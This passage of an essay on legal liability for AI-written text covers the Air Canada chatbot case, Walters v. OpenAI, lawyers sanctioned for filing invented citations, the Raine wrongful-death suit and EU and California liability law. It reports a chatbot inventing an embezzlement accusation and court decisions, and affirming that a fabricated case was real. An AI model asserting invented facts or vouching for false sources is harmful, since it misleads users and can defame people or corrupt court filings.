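Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee had admitted in an email that the chatbot used "misleading words", so nobody needed a watermark or the airline's logs to establish where the answer came from. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It was probably not a modern language model, since Moffatt used it about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one.

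Air Canada lost two further points by not producing evidence. It relied on contract terms but did not supply them, so that defence failed. It also disputed the size of the discount without showing what the bereavement fare had been. Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning that the tribunal assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and awarded $650.88 in damages. (The fares and taxes in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

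The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline never explained its main argument. A company with a better lawyer might get a better result, but probably not by blaming the chatbot. Like the airline, the news company in Reyes's case chose what to put on its own website. Her claim would be for defamation, though, since other people relied on the profile and she did not.

### The journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

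Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI over a statement ChatGPT made about him. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from the group. In May 2025 a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial, on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains.

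The first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. The test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts, and the court considered a reader in Riehl's position. According to ABA Journal, Riehl had seen disclaimers warning that ChatGPT could be wrong. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link to the lawsuit, and it produced the accusation only after further questions. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

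Walters also failed to prove fault, showing neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is true). In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the court refused to hold a provider liable for every invented statement just because its model sometimes invents things. He also warns that comparing a provider with industry standards can make a case expensive, because the parties may have to argue about what the industry and its standards are.

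The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, considers the ruling an incentive for companies to be open about their products' flaws. It quotes OpenAI's terms, in which the company tells users not to treat the output as "a sole source of truth". This incentive seems rather weak, because a provider can show the same warning whether its model invents one accusation in 100 answers or one in 100,000, and lowering that rate costs far more than writing the warning.

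Air Canada lost despite linking to the correct policy, while OpenAI's warnings helped it win. The difference makes sense because Air Canada was describing its own policy to a customer who had no reason to doubt it, while Riehl was asking a general-purpose tool about a document after it had just responded that it could not open it. The rest of the conversation therefore mattered as much as the false sentence, and a log containing only the accusation would have made OpenAI look worse than the full log did.

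Readers of the Reyes profile would not have seen any warnings from OpenAI or another chatbot provider, and the news company could hardly argue that they should have disbelieved its article. The provider could still argue that the editor, the only person who read the answer in the chatbot, had seen the warnings. Reyes's case would be stronger than Walters's in that the news company published the accusation and she lost a contract. The Georgia court did not have to decide whether a provider is responsible for a user's decision to publish. It was also a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow its decision.

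### Lawyers who filed invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited the decisions without checking it. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, so the court asked for copies, and the two lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated authorities in the case.

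On 22 June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also based the penalty on bad faith, because the lawyers kept defending the decisions after others had questioned them. Castel suggested that the case would have looked quite different if they had promptly admitted the mistake.

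The number of such cases has grown quickly. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill (2026). Some of the increase may come from people finding older decisions. Many of the listed cases did not end in a penalty.

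Because lawyers have professional duties, they have faced heavier penalties than people representing themselves for the same mistake. Of the 50 newest cases in Charlotin's database in early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The database recorded no monetary penalty against any of the 28, most of whom received a warning or lost part of their argument. It listed a monetary amount for nine of the lawyers. The largest was $17,200, in a case where the Alabama Supreme Court also referred the lawyer to the bar. The sample is small, and some of the cases were still open.

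Courts rarely needed to know which model had written the false text. Charlotin's entries named a tool in only four of the 50 cases, and one of those listed "Claude or ChatGPT". In 42, the court's decision only implied that someone had used AI. A clerk can find out in a few minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, and the person who filed the citation is responsible for it regardless of its source. A court fined one New York lawyer $1,500 even though he blamed a computer virus.

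Using a specialist legal product does not excuse a lawyer's false citations either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. In April 2026 a California federal court fined a lawyer $2,500 over three cases fabricated by such a tool, although the vendor would be in a much better position to reduce the error rate.

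These sanctions hold people accountable but do little to prevent the errors. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, observes that lawyers keep filing invented cases despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses. Prosecutors and judges have also failed to catch invented cases. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order that contained fabricated citations.

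### A wrongful-death suit against a provider

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, while strict product liability requires proof that the product was defective.

The family of a teen who died by suicide alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the teen's conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). The family also alleges that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

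OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, citing a "full reading of his chat history". It claimed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also relied on its terms of use. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025, under the same headline).

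Both sides therefore rely on the same log. It can show what ChatGPT wrote and how often it suggested that Adam seek help, but not what he would have done if the conversations had stopped. Records of OpenAI's internal warnings might matter more for the negligence claim, because they could show what the company's systems detected and whether anyone had decided how those systems should respond.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated the Raine suit with others against OpenAI (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There were initially twelve cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Of the eight described in the request for coordination, five concerned deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The cases share the question of whether GPT-4o, the model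 behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective (Tech Justice Law Project, *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*), so the exact version matters here, unlike in the Air Canada case.

Thirty-three coordinated suits against OpenAI were pending before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco as of 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability but would not by itself defeat the negligence claims. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design features, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Under that approach, a family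 could sue over a missing safeguard even if it couldn't sue over the ideas in a particular sentence.

The conversations can be hard to obtain even when nobody disputes who wrote them. For *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, KQED also interviewed the newest family to join, who live in Lebanon. Investigators there examined their son's devices, and Focal News reports that the family waited three months without information.

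Eight state attorneys general used a different argument when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly alleging that it had made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, add that the suits also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". If the states can prove this, OpenAI's warnings may help it less than they did in Georgia. A court would have to weigh the company's marketing against its terms, which told users to check every answer.

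### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 has settled much of the argument over whether software is a product or a service. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt national versions.

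The old rules still apply to earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. A record of which model version produced the text, and when the provider released that version, could therefore determine which law a court applies.

A claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning.

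The directive deals with closed systems mainly through its rules on evidence. Once a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The court can also require the company to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. If the company shows that it needs evidence from the claimant, the court can order the claimant to disclose it.

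The court must then presume part of the case in five situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product was defective |
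| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a European family brought a case like the Raines' over a model released in 2027. They could start with the chats on their child's phone and ask for the provider's safety tests and internal warnings. If the provider refused a court order to hand them over, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the provider showed otherwise. If the provider complied but the model was too complex for anyone to explain why it had answered as it did, the family could use the last presumption, but they would still have to show that a defect was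 likely.

A provider can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence resembles Matthias's argument that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. A provider would struggle to use it for a kind of error that ordinary testing reveals, even if no test could have revealed the particular sentence at issue. A provider also cannot use its terms of service to avoid its liability to an injured person.

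### Harms the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property is excluded if it is used only for professional purposes, and data is excluded if it has any professional use. People cannot claim for financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

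Moffatt's wasted money and the damage to Walters's reputation would not qualify under the directive. Reyes lost a contract and her reputation, so she would have to use national defamation law instead. A claim like the Raines' fits the directive much better.

Even when somebody is injured, a court may have to decide whether the software or the information was at fault. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

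If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider could argue that the answer is information. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software, which, unlike a printed page, generates the dangerous advice. The injured person's argument seems better, because a provider can test and change the system before it answers anyone, and the directive expressly includes AI systems. But the Court of Justice has not ruled on this question, and many claims about AI-written text will depend on it.

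### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and California's AB 316

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing under national rules that require fault, including for some harms that product liability leaves out. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

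Reyes may have lost little from the withdrawal. A newsroom writing tool would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the special disclosure power would not have covered it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for her to prove the causal link, and she would still have had to show that the provider was at fault. People unfairly turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system probably lost more, since the disclosure power would have covered many such systems.

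California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This would rule out Air Canada's argument, and it applies equally to a provider, a news company and an editor.

The law does not make any of them liable, however. A defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was also at fault. OpenAI's main defence against the Raines is about causation and Adam's use of ChatGPT, so the law would still allow it. Part of Matthias's responsibility gap also remains, because defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

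### Duties to publish carefully, build carefully and show the evidence

Making publishers responsible is the quickest way to give an injured person somebody to sue. Moffatt needed only a screenshot as evidence, and courts punish lawyers after a simple search shows that the cases they cited don't exist. The publisher or lawyer also has the last chance to stop the mistake. But this approach puts little pressure on the provider to reduce its error rate, and it fails when the publisher is anonymous or has no money.

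Duties on the provider could prevent many more errors, but they are harder to enforce because the claimant has to show what a safer model would have done, and the provider has most of the evidence. *Walters* also shows how much a warning can protect a provider when the only reader was sceptical. So far, the coordinated suits in San Francisco have mainly shown that many people want stricter duties, though they could still establish them.

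Evidence rules change what happens when the facts are unavailable, but they don't decide who should have taken care. Without them, a provider that keeps its tests secret benefits if the claimant can't prove a defect. Under the EU directive, a provider that refuses to disclose evidence can lose that part of the case. Air Canada faced a smaller version of this consequence when it didn't say what its fare was. American courts can also force a provider to hand over logs, as the *New York Times* litigation has shown, but individuals with small claims could rarely afford to litigate for them.

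A provider can still avoid producing evidence by not keeping it. The directive's disclosure rule covers evidence at the company's disposal, so a provider that routinely deletes chats after 30 days may have nothing to hand over by the time somebody sues. A judge might be suspicious if the provider deleted chats after a complaint, but routine deletion also protects users' privacy. Lawmakers would have to require providers to keep certain records longer to close this gap, which would expose everyone's conversations to more searches.

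Better proof of which model wrote the text would not have changed the outcome of any decided case. A watermark in the Air Canada chatbot's answer would have been irrelevant, although the airline's chat log would have mattered if Moffatt had not taken a screenshot. In *Walters*, everyone already knew that ChatGPT had written the accusation, and a complete log helped OpenAI. In *Mata*, Schwartz and LoDuca had to check their filing regardless of where the citations came from.

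In the Raine case, records of the model's version, its safety tests and OpenAI's internal warnings could still affect the result. For Reyes, proof of origin would matter mainly if she sued the provider and it denied that its model had written the profile.
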